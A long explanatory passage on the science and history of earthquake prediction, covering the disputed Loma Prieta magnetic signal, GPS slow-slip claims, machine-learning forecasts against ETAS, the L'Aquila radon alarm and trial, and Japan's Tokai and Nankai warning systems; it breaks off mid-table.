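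Physicists proposed several explanations for the magnetic signal. Gonsalves and Cicerone (2005), in *Magnetic Field Precursors to the 1989 M7.1 Loma Prieta Earthquake, CA*, favoured one in which small ruptures along the fault push groundwater through the rock. The water carries ions, so its flow is an electric current and produces a magnetic field. In another, conductive water generates the signal by moving through the Earth's magnetic field. In a third, stress makes the rock more conductive, which amplifies ordinary magnetic noise. None was fully satisfactory, and having three possible mechanisms did not make it more certain that the signal was a real precursor.

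Nearly everyone who studied the Loma Prieta magnetic signal had used data from only the two months around the earthquake. Thomas, Love and Johnston (2009), in *On the reported magnetic precursor of the 1989 Loma Prieta earthquake*, obtained 21 months of data and the instrument's logbook. They found that the noise level had also shifted in March 1989, December 1989 and June 1990. The noise was highest in July 1990, when there was no large earthquake to explain it. On 10 July a technician replaced an amplifier, and the noise returned to its early 1989 levels.

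They then compared the Corralitos readings with those from magnetic observatories in Fresno, California, and Kakioka, Japan, more than 8,000 kilometres away. Activity on the Sun disturbs the magnetic field worldwide, so readings from distant instruments should rise and fall together. Between 5 October and the earthquake, the Corralitos readings followed those from Fresno and Kakioka, but at a much higher level. A faulty amplifier would produce this pattern by exaggerating the ordinary worldwide signal, whereas signals from a source in the fault would not have matched the changes in Japan.

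The instrument had a built-in, constant artificial signal that was supposed to reveal faults. The signal stayed normal throughout, including in the weeks before the July 1990 repair, so the Stanford team had good reason to believe the instrument was working. Nobody can now examine the original voltages because the system stored only the averages.

Thomas and colleagues concede that the jump three hours before the earthquake looks like a remarkable coincidence. It looks less remarkable in the full record, which contains a similar jump around 25 March 1990. If the changes before the earthquake were precursors, the changes at other times were presumably false alarms. The original team responded in *Comments on "On the reported magnetic precursor of the 1989 Loma Prieta earthquake"* (Fraser-Smith, McPhee and colleagues, 2013). The question would be hard to settle from one damaged record, so later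 earthquakes matter more.

### Later magnetic searches

Researchers installed more magnetometers across California, but after ten years and several large earthquakes they had not recorded another signal like the one at Corralitos. The instruments around Parkfield also recorded no magnetic precursor before the 2004 earthquake there.

Two groups also reported a magnetic precursor to the 1993 Guam earthquake. Thomas, Love and colleagues (2009), in *On the reported magnetic precursor of the 1993 Guam earthquake*, found problems in both analyses and traced the magnetic changes to normal worldwide activity.

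The company QuakeFinder reported an increase in magnetic pulses before a 2007 earthquake near Alum Rock, California. *Assessment of a claimed ultra-low frequency electromagnetic (ULFEM) earthquake precursor* shows that the result depended on how strong and how long a pulse had to be to be counted, and there was no physical reason to choose one threshold over another. The increase did not recur before another Alum Rock earthquake in 2010. Pulses were also more common at the hours when people are most active, which suggests that they came from machinery or traffic.

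In a more careful search in 2022, researchers from Google and QuakeFinder compared magnetic records from the days before Californian earthquakes with records from ordinary days. They were right to include ordinary days. The researchers reported a modest signal 24 to 72 hours before the earthquakes, but said it was too weak for prediction. The result is based on only 19 earthquakes, so it needs repeating on new ones.

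### Slip in the last two hours

Satellite positioning is a more direct way to look for a precursor. If a fault starts to slip slowly before an earthquake, the ground above it should move. GPS stations measure ground movement, but over a few hours the errors in their measured positions are usually much larger than the expected movement.

Quentin Bletery and Jean-Mathieu Nocquet, of the Université Côte d'Azur in France, tried to overcome this by combining many earthquakes. In July 2023 they reported in *Science* that the ground seemed to move in the expected direction during the last two hours before large earthquakes, and that the movement accelerated. They used 3,026 records of the 48 hours before 90 earthquakes of M7 or more, from stations within 500 kilometres. Their method had four steps:

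1. Calculate which way each station would move if the fault began slipping at the point where the earthquake later started.
2. Every five minutes, multiply the station's measured movement by the expected movement. The result is positive if the station moved the expected way and negative if it moved the opposite way.
3. Divide by the square of the station's noise level, so that noisy stations count for less.
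4. Add up the results from all stations and earthquakes.

In symbols, the total at time t is

S(t) = Σ u(t)·g / σ²

where u is the measured movement, g the expected movement and σ the noise. Random errors should mostly cancel out in the sum, while a small movement common to many earthquakes should build up.

Errors at different stations cancel only if they are independent, and they are not. Errors in the satellites' assumed orbits, or in the correction for the atmosphere, can shift a whole network of stations in the same direction. Geodesists call this common-mode noise. If it happens to shift one network in the expected direction before its earthquake, hundreds of records can add the same error to the total.

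Within a week of publication, the geologists Judith Hubbard and Kyle Bradley reproduced the pattern using only noise from distant stations, as they reported in their newsletter, *Earthquake Insights*. According to Temblor's *Do earthquakes produce signals before they rupture?*, the two-hour signal disappeared when they removed the common-mode noise.

### The reply and what it leaves open

Bletery and Nocquet (2024), in *Do large earthquakes start with a precursory phase of slow slip?*, repeated this test and got the same result. For the 31 earthquakes with at least ten stations more than 200 kilometres away, they averaged the records from those distant stations and subtracted the average from every record, and the signal disappeared. When they replaced every record with the average, a similar signal appeared.

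They argued that the subtraction might also remove real movement. Distant stations move very little, but there are many of them, and together they account for about 30% of the expected signal. To test this, they added an artificial two-hour slip to real GPS noise recorded 48 to 24 hours before each earthquake. Subtracting the average removed the artificial signal too.

This shows that the filter can fail, but it supports the original claim less than it first seems to. The outcome changed when they used noise from other periods, and subtracting the average generally made the artificial signal easier to see. The reported slip therefore disappeared under a filter that usually helps to reveal real slip.

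The reply also has better arguments. Past records suggest that common-mode noise would produce such a pattern right before the earthquakes well under 1% of the time. The signal is also strongest when the calculation assumes slip where the earthquake later began, in nearly the direction the fault later moved. Bletery and Nocquet say that their tests support the existence of the slow slip but do not prove it.

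A 2010 M7.1 earthquake in Baja California supplies about a fifth of the total weight, twice as much as the M9 Tohoku earthquake. Removing any one earthquake leaves the general pattern intact, but removing the three with the most weight greatly weakens it. A real signal would weaken too, because those three have the best records. Applying the same calculation, unchanged, to the next few dozen large earthquakes would test whether the signal is real.

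Even a real signal would be far from a warning. If 90 earthquakes contributed equally, combining them would improve the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of about √90, or 9.5. Someone watching a single fault would not have this advantage and would not know the starting point or direction of slip in advance.

They would also have to check continuously. A year has 4,380 two-hour periods, so a test that gave a false alarm in 1% of them would produce about 44 false alarms a year for each place it monitored. Most places go decades or centuries between magnitude 7 earthquakes.

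GPS signals pass through the upper atmosphere on their way to the ground, so they can also show changes there. Pulinets and colleagues found unusual changes in the week before the 1999 Hector Mine earthquake in California. *On the reported ionospheric precursor of the 1999 Hector Mine, California earthquake* (2012) recounts that another group attributed them to the Sun and the Earth's magnetic field. A later worldwide study of earthquakes from 2000 to 2014 found that the apparent link between earthquakes and such changes was no longer statistically significant after the effects of solar activity were removed.

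### A neural network and a two-number formula

Machine learning can search for far more complicated patterns than a person could. It also makes researchers more likely to find patterns that do not exist, or to use far more computation than necessary to rediscover simple ones.

In 2018 Phoebe DeVries and colleagues at Harvard and Google published a neural network that predicted where aftershocks would occur. They divided the area around each past mainshock into blocks, and the network used the calculated stress changes in each block to estimate which blocks would have aftershocks. It did not predict when aftershocks or the next mainshock would occur.

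They scored the network by how often it ranked a block with an aftershock above one without. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect ranking 1. The network scored about 0.85, while a standard stress calculation scored 0.58.

The following year, Arnaud Mignan and Marco Broccardo matched the network's score with a formula that had two adjustable numbers, compared with the network's 13,451. The formula used only a block's distance from the fault rupture and how much the fault had slipped. The network had therefore beaten a poor method, but its score did not show that aftershocks follow a complicated hidden pattern. Mignan and Broccardo also reviewed other studies that used neural networks to predict earthquakes and found that simpler models had generally done as well.

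### The trial in China

A group at the University of Texas at Austin and its partners went further and made predictions in advance. Their program used electromagnetic and sound recordings from stations in south-western China. Each week in a 30-week trial in 2021, it predicted whether there would be an earthquake the following week, and if so where and how large. The results, published in 2023, were:

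| | Earthquake | No earthquake |
|---|---|---|
| Program predicted one | 14 hits | 8 false alarms |
| Program predicted none | 1 miss | 7 correct |

News reports gave the program's success rate as 70%, because it was correct in 21 of 30 weeks. But half of the weeks had an earthquake, because the trial counted fairly small ones. Predicting an earthquake every week would have been right 50% of the time. When the program predicted one, it was right 64% of the time, a probability gain of about 1.3.

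Placing the 22 alarms in random weeks would produce 14 or more hits about 1.8% of the time. But the program came first among about 600 entries in a competition, and if all 600 had guessed this way, about 11 would be expected to do as well. This calculation considers only timing, and the program also put its 14 successful predictions within about 300 kilometres of the earthquakes, so it may have had some skill. A fair test would compare it with a simple rule based on where and when earthquakes had recently struck. The trial also provides little evidence about large earthquakes, which were too rare to test in 30 weeks.

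This was nonetheless a better test than most, because the researchers made their predictions before the earthquakes and counted the quiet weeks. By contrast, Társilo Girona and Kyriaki Drymoni already knew the dates of the two large earthquakes they studied, in Alaska in 2018 and at Ridgecrest in 2019. In 2024 they reported that they had used machine learning to find unusual small earthquakes in the months before both. Hubbard and Bradley doubted that the method would predict new earthquakes.

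### Neural models against ETAS

Most of the recent machine-learning work aims at forecasts, not yes-or-no predictions, so its benchmark is ETAS, a model that already uses the clustering of earthquakes. *EarthquakeNPP* (Stockman, Lawson and Werner, 2024) tested five neural models against ETAS on Californian earthquakes from 1971 to 2021, and none did better overall.

All five models had shown promising results, but nobody had compared them with ETAS. An earlier test that several research groups used had two serious problems. One was that it covered Japan from 1990 to 2020 but left out November 2010 to December 2011, when people there most needed a good forecast. This excluded the Tohoku earthquake and most of its aftershocks, because the sequence was "too long" and an outlier.

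It also alternated between periods for training the models and periods for testing them, so a model could learn from earthquakes that came just after the ones it was supposed to forecast. The week after a large earthquake often has unusually many earthquakes, so data from that week partly reveal the large one that came before. Computer scientists call this data leakage. Stockman and colleagues trained every model on earlier earthquakes and tested it on later ones.

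Two of the neural models could simulate earthquakes quickly enough for a daily test. For each day, the researchers ran 10,000 simulations of the next 24 hours and checked whether the real earthquakes looked extreme in comparison. A perfectly calibrated model should pass on about 95% of days.

| Share of days passed | ETAS | SMASH | DSTPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| All California, number of earthquakes | 95.8% | 86.2% | 86.7% |
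| All California, locations | 92.0% | 68.6% | 88.6% |
| Southern California, number of earthquakes | 92.6% | 69.6% | 27.4% |
| Southern California, locations | 88.3% | 51.1% | 6.1% |

A very vague forecast can pass without being useful, so the researchers scored the other three neural models by the probability they gave to what actually happened. Some came close to ETAS on timing, and occasionally did slightly better, but ETAS was always better on location.

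Much of the difference arises because none of the neural models used the magnitudes of past earthquakes, although an M7 causes vastly more aftershocks than an M3. Some also considered as few as the last 20 earthquakes, while ETAS uses the whole catalogue. The neural models did best in quiet periods, when the background rate changes slowly, whereas ETAS assumes it is constant.

The benchmark is therefore evidence against these five models, not against machine learning in general. RECAST, an earlier neural model that did include magnitudes, beat a version of ETAS that ignored location when trained on more than about 10,000 earthquakes. After the M7.2 El Mayor–Cucapah earthquake of 2010, ETAS itself at first forecast too few aftershocks, as did both of the neural models that were simulated.

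Stockman and colleagues used earthquakes that had already happened, so their test is retrospective. Even when a model is trained on earlier data and tested on later data, researchers who can see the results may keep adjusting it until it does well on that period. A prospective test would require them to stop changing the trained model and then wait for new earthquakes.

### How hindsight produces precursors

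The Corralitos record shows how much freedom a search can have. Someone looking for a precursor could examine nine frequency bands over the last three hours, day, week or month, which gives 36 combinations. Suppose each has a 1% chance of looking unusual. If they were independent, the chance that at least one would look unusual is

1 − 0.99³⁶ = 30%

Neighbouring bands are not independent, so the true figure would be lower. But the searcher can also choose what counts as unusual, and can count a fall in the noise as well as a rise. Reporting only the combination that worked, with its 1% probability, makes the evidence look much stronger than it is.

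A second problem is the lack of records from quiet periods. Imagine a region with an M6 once every ten years and a signal that appears on the day before 90% of them. This would look like a breakthrough. But if the signal also appears on 2% of all days, the chance of an M6 the day after a signal is only

0.9 × (1/3,650) / 0.02 = 1.2%

About 1 in every 81 alarms would be followed by an earthquake. That rate is 45 times the base rate and well worth knowing, but the other 80 alarms would be false. If the signal appeared on 20% of days, the chance of an earthquake following it would be about 0.1%. Someone who studies only the days before earthquakes cannot tell these two cases apart.

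Unreported failures make this problem worse, because scientists usually write a paper about an instrument near an earthquake only if it recorded something unusual. If 100 instruments have each been near a large earthquake and five recorded something unusual by chance, the published literature may contain five apparent precursors and few of the 95 failures.

More data do not automatically solve these problems, because a larger archive also contains more coincidences. Researchers can address them by writing down the signal, threshold, area and time window, then counting every alarm and every miss from that day on. Very few reported precursors have been tested this way.

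### Do large earthquakes begin differently?

In 1997 Robert Geller, David Jackson, Yan Kagan and Francesco Mulargia, all critics of VAN, argued in the *Science* article *Earthquakes Cannot Be Predicted* that even a more careful search would not make prediction possible. In their view, the Earth's crust is always close to failure, so any small earthquake has some chance of growing into a large one. Physicists call this state self-organized criticality. Whether a rupture keeps growing depends on fine details of stress and strength across a large volume of rock, and nobody can measure these.

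If this is right, a large earthquake is a small one that did not stop. With b equal to 1, about one in 10,000 earthquakes that reach M3 also reach M7. Even with an instrument that detected the start of every earthquake, people could predict only with those odds that an M3 would grow to M7.

Critics replied that the crust is not equally close to failure everywhere and at all times. Lynn Sykes and others pointed to the San Francisco Bay area, which had far fewer strong earthquakes in the decades after the great 1906 earthquake than in the decades before, apparently because that earthquake had relieved much of the stress. This is a good argument against completely random timing, but it supports forecasts over decades more than predictions over days.

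Laboratory experiments give better reason to hope for a short-term signal. When researchers push blocks of rock together until they slip, slow slip regularly speeds up before the sudden break. In experiments and models, this phase lasts on the order of a microsecond. Bletery and Nocquet point out that it could last much longer on a real fault, where strength varies from place to place. They also acknowledge that researchers often observe slow slip on natural faults without a large earthquake following.

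Seismologists have compared the first moments of large and small earthquakes to test whether an earthquake's final size is decided at the start. In 2005 Erik Olson and Richard Allen reported that the first few seconds of shaking gave some indication of final size, while the fault was still breaking. In 2019 Satoshi Ide compared earthquakes that began at nearly the same place off northern Japan and found many pairs, one large and one small, whose recordings started almost identically. This would be expected if the final size is not decided at the start.

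Also in 2019, Diego Melgar and Gavin Hayes reported that very large earthquakes start to look different from smaller ones after about 10 to 15 seconds. Men-Andrin Meier and colleagues later argued that a trend of this kind came largely from how researchers had selected the earthquakes. The disagreement matters for early warning, where a few seconds can change how many people get an alert, but any such signal would appear only after the earthquake had begun.

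Even if large earthquakes start with slow slip, predicting one would require a difference that appears before the rupture. The slip before an M7 would have to look different from the slip before an M4, which is about a thousand times as common, and from slow slip that stops without an earthquake.

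## L'Aquila, Italy, 2009: a radon alarm, an official reassurance and a trial

A swarm of small earthquakes that will die out looks much like one that will end in a large earthquake. In early 2009, a swarm shook L'Aquila, a city in the mountains of central Italy, for three months. A local technician said radon gas was a sign that a damaging earthquake was coming, and officials tried to calm the public. An M6.3 earthquake then killed 309 people.

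In the trial that followed, the prosecutors objected to what the defendants had told residents about the danger. Many people misremember the trial as a punishment for failing to predict an earthquake.

### From January to 6 April

Small earthquakes around L'Aquila became more frequent in January 2009, according to *Operational Earthquake Forecasting* (Jordan, Chen and colleagues, 2011), the report of an international commission that the Italian government appointed after the disaster. Residents felt several of them, and some schools sent pupils outside. The area was already among the most dangerous on Italy's official hazard map.

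Giampaolo Giuliani, a technician at the Gran Sasso physics laboratory near the city, measured radon with gamma-ray detectors he had designed himself. Radon is a radioactive gas that seeps out of rocks containing uranium, and Giuliani believed that more of it escaped before earthquakes. The international commission counted at least two of his predictions, on 17 February and 30 March, as false alarms.

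In the second and better-known prediction, on 29 March, Giuliani told the mayor of Sulmona, about 55 kilometres south-east of L'Aquila, to expect a damaging earthquake within 6 to 24 hours. Vans with loudspeakers urged people to leave their homes. No damaging earthquake struck in that time, and the authorities reported Giuliani for spreading alarm. The prediction gave a place and a time window but no magnitude beyond "damaging". Anyone who left because of the warning would have returned home days before the real earthquake, which struck L'Aquila instead.

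On 30 March an M4.1 earthquake, the largest of the swarm so far, shook L'Aquila. Officials had been saying that nobody had a proven way to predict earthquakes, that such swarms were common in the region and that the chance of a much larger earthquake remained small. All three statements were true, but the officials left out that the swarm had raised that chance.

The Civil Protection Department called a meeting of its scientific advisers, the Major Risks Commission, in L'Aquila on 31 March. Accounts in English differ on what the commission concluded. According to Jordan and colleagues, the advisers saw no reason to call a series of small earthquakes "a sure precursor of a strong event". Mutter (2012), in *Italian seismologists*, quotes them as seeing "no reason to suppose" that it could be "the prelude to a strong event", though they also said that a major earthquake could not be ruled out.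 The first statement is correct, but the second is wrong because any such series can be a prelude, even if few are.

The public heard an even more reassuring message in a television interview recorded before the meeting. Bernardo De Bernardinis, the department's deputy head, said scientists saw no danger because the small earthquakes were steadily releasing energy. He agreed with the interviewer that people could relax with a glass of wine.

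The claim about energy was false. An M6.3 earthquake releases about 2,000 times as much energy as an M4.1, so even dozens of earthquakes like the one on 30 March would have made almost no difference. Earthquakes cluster, so a swarm is a reason for slightly more concern.

Two more earthquakes, of M3.9 and M3.5, struck in the few hours before the mainshock. Some families spent the night outdoors, as people in L'Aquila had traditionally done after a strong tremor. Others later said they had stayed in bed because of the official reassurance. The M6.3 mainshock struck at 3:32 a.m. on 6 April. It destroyed about 20,000 buildings or left them uninhabitable, and displaced more than 65,000 people.

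Giuliani later said that his radon readings had risen sharply that night and that he had warned friends and relatives. The international commission found no evidence that he had given the authorities a valid prediction of the mainshock. It also noted that his media statements before and after the earthquake contradicted each other.

### The charge, the convictions and the appeals

Prosecutors charged De Bernardinis and six scientists and engineers, all of whom had attended the meeting of 31 March, with manslaughter and injury through negligence. They argued that the seven had assessed the danger superficially and given the public incomplete, imprecise and contradictory information. They also had to show that this had caused deaths, so the case focused on people who would probably have left their homes if nobody had reassured them.

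Scientists abroad often described the charge differently from the prosecutors. The American Association for the Advancement of Science, for example, told Italy's president that it was "unfair and naive" to charge the men with failing to warn of an impending earthquake. This would have been a good defence against a charge of failing to predict the earthquake, but prosecutors had not accused them of that.

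The case went through three courts:

| Date | Court | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| October 2012 | Trial court in L'Aquila | Convicted all seven over 29 of the deaths and sentenced each to six years, two more than prosecutors had requested |
| November 2014 | Appeal court | Acquitted the six scientists and engineers, and cut De Bernardinis's sentence to two years, suspended |
| November 2015 | Court of Cassation, Italy's highest court of appeal | Upheld the six acquittals and De Bernardinis's conviction |

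The courts therefore treated the scientific advice separately from the public reassurance. In the end, they upheld only the conviction of the official who had told people on television that there was no danger.

The first verdict may have encouraged officials to warn too readily. In early 2013, after a week of small earthquakes in the Garfagnana, a valley in Tuscany, mayors told residents to sleep away from home. No earthquake struck that night. Franco Gabrielli, who then led the Civil Protection Department, called the alarm "the poisoned fruit of the L'Aquila sentence".

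### What the international commission found about radon

Thomas Jordan of the Southern California Earthquake Center led the international commission, which had ten members from nine countries. The government asked the commission what scientists knew about short-term prediction and how officials should use possible warning signs.

Radon was a reasonable thing to study. In 1966 researchers reported a sharp rise in groundwater radon near the epicentre of an M5.3 earthquake in Tashkent, Uzbekistan. Laboratory experiments in the early 1980s showed that rock gives off more radon as it breaks. By 2009 scientists had published 125 reports of radon changes before 86 earthquakes.

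However, Jordan and colleagues found no consistent pattern in these reports of radon changes. The changes came from hours to months before the earthquakes, whose magnitudes ranged from below 1.5 to 7.9. Some instruments were about 1,000 kilometres from the epicentre. Half of any amount of radon decays within 3.8 days, so the gas cannot travel far from its source. Yet distant instruments often recorded a change when closer ones did not. Only about 10% of all radon anomalies came before an earthquake. Records lasting decades in Iceland and along the San Andreas fault did not support radon as a reliable precursor either.

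An earlier experiment at the Gran Sasso laboratory shows why a few coincidences between radon spikes and earthquakes prove little. The experiment recorded six radon spikes between March 1998 and June 1999, and two earthquakes (M4.7 and M3.1) struck within 100 kilometres during that time. Even if each earthquake had followed a spike, the other four spikes would have been false alarms.

The international commission interviewed Giuliani in May 2009 and was not convinced that his readings had any connection with earthquakes. He had no quantitative procedure for testing the link and no satisfactory way to distinguish an anomaly from ordinary variation, so there was no fixed definition of a signal by which to count false alarms.

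Better instruments also detected no warning. Two laser strainmeters about 20 kilometres from the epicentre recorded nothing unusual before the rupture, so any earlier slip at its starting point must have had less than 0.00005% of the mainshock's seismic moment, smaller than an M2.1 earthquake. A magnetic station only 6 kilometres from the epicentre recorded no precursor either. Looking back through their data, other researchers reported unusual temperatures measured by satellite and changes in spring water, but nobody established that these were related to the earthquake.

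Similarly, the commission found no short-term prediction method worldwide that was both reliable and better than a simple reference forecast. It cited an international review that had considered 40 proposed precursors by 1994. The reviewers rejected 31, left four undecided and put five on a preliminary list, two of them based on a single observation each. The commission still recommended continuing the research.

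### A large gain and a small probability

Unlike the radon readings, the small earthquakes gave some information about the chance of a larger one. A conference abstract by van Stiphout, Wiemer and Marzocchi (2009), *Time-Dependent Risk Estimation and Cost-Benefit Analysis for Mitigation Actions*, gives a 2 to 5% chance that a moderate earthquake will be followed by one at least as large. With a b-value of 1, only about one in 160 earthquakes of M4.1 or more reaches M6.3. Multiplying these figures gives a chance of roughly 1 in 8,000 to 1 in 3,000 that the M4.1 earthquake of 30 March would be followed by an M6.3.

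Gulia, Tormann and colleagues (2016), in *Short-term probabilistic earthquake risk assessment considering time-dependent b values*, calculated the daily chance of an M6.3 or larger within 20 kilometres of the epicentre, using only earthquakes before the mainshock. They estimated that such an earthquake strikes there about once every 1,200 years. This gives a base rate of about 0.0002% a day (the paper prints 0.002%, which does not fit its own figure of 1,200 years). The estimates for the last day were:

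| Method | Chance in one day | Gain over the base rate |
|---|---|---|
| Two versions of ETAS | 0.005% and 0.01% | about 20 and 45 |
| Recent earthquake rate, usual b-value | 0.01% | about 45 |
| Recent earthquake rate and recent b-value | 0.45% | about 2,000 |

Even with a gain of 45, the probability of such an earthquake that day was only 0.01%, because the starting probability was very small. If officials had evacuated on every day with this forecast, they would have been wrong about 9,999 times out of 10,000.

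The bottom row is so much higher because the b-value fell from 1.0 to 0.66 in the last week, so a larger share of the earthquakes were relatively big. The catalogue started at M1.3, five units below M6.3. One in 100,000 (10⁵) of its earthquakes would reach M6.3 if b were 1, compared with about one in 2,000 (10^(0.66 × 5)) if b were 0.66. That difference alone multiplies the probability by 50.

In laboratory experiments, the b-value of tiny fractures often falls as stressed rock approaches failure, which gives some reason to take the fall in b seriously. But Gulia and colleagues examined a sequence whose outcome they already knew. They say the method needs testing on many other sequences, including ones without a mainshock, and then on future earthquakes. Until then, nobody knows how often b falls in a similar way without a mainshock following.

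Jordan and colleagues retrospectively applied another method, based on how often past earthquakes had foreshocks, and got about a 0.8% chance over three days. The estimates differ widely, but according to all of them an earthquake was very unlikely on any particular day.

### When it pays to evacuate

Whether to act on such a probability depends on what the action costs. Suppose protecting people costs C, and an earthquake would cause an extra loss L if nobody protected them. Acting costs C whatever happens. Waiting costs nothing if there is no earthquake and L if there is one, so its average cost is the probability P multiplied by L. Acting is cheaper on average when

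P > C/L

As an illustration, suppose the chance of a large earthquake is 1 in 1,000 per day, and 0.4% of residents would die in it. The second figure is roughly the 309 deaths divided by L'Aquila's population of about 70,000. A resident's daily risk of death from the earthquake is then

0.001 × 0.004 = 0.000004

or 4 in a million. Gulia and colleagues valued a life at $1 million and considered evacuation costs of $20, $50 and $500 per person per day. At that value, the risk is worth $4 a day, so even the cheapest evacuation costs five times as much as the loss it would prevent. Evacuating all 70,000 residents at $50 each would cost $3.5 million a day and save an average of 0.28 lives, or $12.5 million per life saved.

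The illustrative 1 in 1,000 is also ten times the higher ETAS estimate for L'Aquila. In *When are mitigation actions warranted*, van Stiphout, Wiemer and Marzocchi (2010) combined forecasts for the city with estimates of building damage and casualties, and concluded that evacuation is "rarely cost-effective". They recommended concentrating on the weakest buildings and those on the poorest soil, where an earthquake would kill a larger share of the occupants.

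The table gives the daily probability above which the benefit of evacuating exceeds its cost, with a life valued at $1 million. The 2% risk of death in a weak building is also illustrative.

| Cost per person per day | Average resident, 0.4% risk of death | Weak building, 2% risk of death |
|---|---|---|
| $20 | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| $50 | 1.25% | 0.25% |
| $500 | 12.5% | 2.5% |

The ETAS estimates are far below every threshold. The 0.45% estimate based on the falling b-value exceeds two of them, both for weak buildings. In a more detailed calculation, Gulia and colleagues also found that evacuating the most vulnerable buildings would have been justified three days before the earthquake, at $50 a day. Their result differs from van Stiphout and colleagues' mainly because they used a much higher probability, so the case for evacuating L'Aquila depends on a forecasting method that nobody had tested.

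It also depends on the value of a life. US government agencies often use figures above $10 million. At $10 million, every threshold falls to a tenth of its value, and the illustrative 1 in 1,000 would justify evacuating even an average resident at a cost of $20, but not $50. Jordan and colleagues add that false alarms can reduce the public's trust in officials, which is hard to express in money, and that the probabilities are very uncertain.

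### Why a failed prediction is no reassurance

The rule also applies to precautions smaller than evacuation. Suppose someone in a weak building would pay $2 to avoid the discomfort of a night in the car. With the same 2% risk of death if an earthquake strikes and a life valued at $1 million, the threshold is 2/20,000, or 0.01%, about the same as the higher ETAS estimate. Evacuating the city may have been unjustified even though sleeping in the car after two strong tremors was a sensible choice for some families. By telling people that there was no danger, De Bernardinis discouraged them from making that choice.

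Officials were justified in saying that Giuliani's prediction had no scientific basis. But if radon readings contain no information about earthquakes, neither does a failed prediction based on them. The Sulmona alarm did not change the chance of a large earthquake, which was well above normal because of the swarm. Saying that there would be no earthquake was itself a prediction, with no better basis than Giuliani's.

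Without predicting the earthquake, officials could have accurately said that a destructive one was very unlikely in the next few days but many times more likely than usual. They could have added that people in weak buildings might prefer to sleep elsewhere after a strong tremor.

### Publishing probabilities in quiet times

In 2009 Italy had no procedure for issuing short-term earthquake forecasts. Jordan and colleagues recommended that the Civil Protection Department publish earthquake probabilities continuously, including when they are low. People would then see how much the probabilities normally vary and could compare a rumour with an official figure. If the department published them only during a crisis, it would have to explain small probabilities for the first time to people who were already frightened.

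The long-term forecast gives about a 15% chance of an M6 earthquake somewhere in Italy in any year, or about 1 in 2,200 on any day. Someone who regularly sees that number can better understand a daily chance of 1 in 10,000 near one city, where the chance is normally about 1 in 400,000.

The commission also advised officials to decide in advance which probabilities would trigger which actions, and to have an independent expert panel evaluate both the official forecasts and outside predictions. It wanted every official model tested continuously against future earthquakes. Such tests had already begun in Italy on 1 August 2009, as Werner, Zechar and colleagues (2010) describe in *Retrospective Evaluation of the Five-Year and Ten-Year CSEP-Italy Earthquake Forecasts*.

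Some seismologists doubt that daily probabilities are worth the effort. Kelin Wang, who had led the reconstruction of the Haicheng prediction, and Garry Rogers argued in 2014 that preparedness should not fluctuate from day to day or week to week. Their strongest argument is that a sound building protects its occupants whether or not anyone has issued a forecast. Jordan and colleagues agree that enforcing strict building codes and strengthening old buildings protect people most effectively. But strengthening a medieval city takes decades, and meanwhile its residents have to decide where to sleep after a strong tremor.

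## Japan, 1978–2026: from predicting the Tokai earthquake to stating probabilities

Japan spent nearly forty years preparing to predict a great earthquake in the Tokai region, on the Pacific coast between Tokyo and Nagoya. A law passed in 1978 allowed the prime minister to shut down much of the region if instruments showed that the earthquake was imminent. No prime minister ever did so, and the earthquake has not yet happened.

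In 2017 the government stopped relying on such a prediction. After a large earthquake, officials now announce that an even larger one has become more likely, though still very unlikely. They have done this three times since 2024.

### Why seismologists expected a Tokai earthquake

The Philippine Sea plate slides beneath south-western Japan along the Nankai Trough, which runs from Suruga Bay, near Mount Fuji, to the sea off Kyushu. Great earthquakes have struck there roughly every 90 to 200 years. The 1854 rupture extended into Suruga Bay. The next series, in 1944 and 1946, broke the rest of the plate boundary but seemed to stop short of the bay, so the Tokai section, around the bay, had apparently been building up strain since 1854.

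The seismologist Kiyoo Mogi warned in 1969 that a great earthquake could strike the Tokai region within decades. In 1976 Katsuhiko Ishibashi argued that it could come at any time. Both relied on seismic gap reasoning, which later did badly in tests around the Pacific. The Tokai case was also weak because no known earthquake had broken the Suruga Bay section without its neighbours, so that section might not break until the next earthquake along the whole Nankai Trough.

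### The 1978 law and the slip it relied on

The Large-Scale Earthquake Countermeasures Act set out a chain of decisions:

1. The Japan Meteorological Agency monitors the region day and night.
2. If the readings look abnormal, the agency calls a meeting of an expert panel.
3. If the panel concludes that the earthquake is imminent, the head of the agency tells the prime minister.
4. The prime minister consults the cabinet and issues a warning.

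The warning would have stopped trains, closed schools, banks and many other businesses, and sent people away from parts of the coast. Nobody could have kept this up for long, so the system needed a precursor that appeared only hours or days before the earthquake.

The planners relied on detecting pre-slip, which is slow sliding on part of the plate boundary before the main rupture. They expected it to squeeze or stretch the rock above enough for borehole strainmeters to detect. The main evidence for pre-slip came from 1944, when surveyors happened to be measuring ground heights near Kakegawa, in the Tokai region. Their readings disagreed in a way that suggested the ground had tilted shortly before that year's great earthquake. This was a single observation with old instruments, and critics thought measurement errors could explain it.

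The agency acknowledged that pre-slip might be too small to detect. Mogi chaired the expert panel from 1991 but resigned in 1996, after failing to persuade the government to allow for uncertainty in its warnings. The agency later introduced intermediate levels of information, but these gave no probability. Outside Japan, sensitive strainmeters detected no clear pre-slip before the Parkfield earthquake of 2004 or the L'Aquila earthquake of 2009.

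### Disasters elsewhere and the decision of 2017

While officials watched Tokai, the worst earthquakes struck elsewhere in Japan. An M7.3 earthquake killed more than 6,400 people in and around Kobe in 1995. The M9 Tohoku earthquake and its tsunami left more than 18,000 dead or missing in 2011. In 2016 an M6.5 earthquake struck Kumamoto, on Kyushu, and an M7.3 followed 28 hours later.

The Tokai system did not cover any of these places, so the earthquakes there were not failures of its method. They do show the risk of preparing the public for a warning in one region while other regions have faults that are just as dangerous. *Start of Nankai Trough Earthquake Information* (Shimoyama, Fukuyama and colleagues, 2021) explains that the Tohoku earthquake also led the government to reconsider the whole Nankai Trough.

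In 2017 the government's disaster council concluded that current science could not predict earthquakes with enough certainty. On 1 November that year, the agency stopped issuing information that covered only the Tokai earthquake, according to Shimada, a city in the region. The 1978 law remains in force, but the agency no longer issues the predictions that would lead to a prime minister's warning.

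### What triggers a Nankai Trough advisory

The present system began on 31 May 2019. If an earthquake of M6.8 or more strikes in or near the expected source area, or the plate boundary starts to slip slowly in an unusual way, the agency announces an investigation and convenes a panel. The panel then uses the moment magnitude, which takes longer to calculate but measures large earthquakes more reliably. A leaflet from the Japan Meteorological Agency (2019) and a later notice from Kagawa Prefecture (2025) give three possible outcomes:

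| What the panel finds | Announcement | What officials ask of residents |
|---|---|---|
| M8 or more on the plate boundary | Warning | Leave for a week if a tsunami could arrive before they escape; elsewhere, stay ready to flee |
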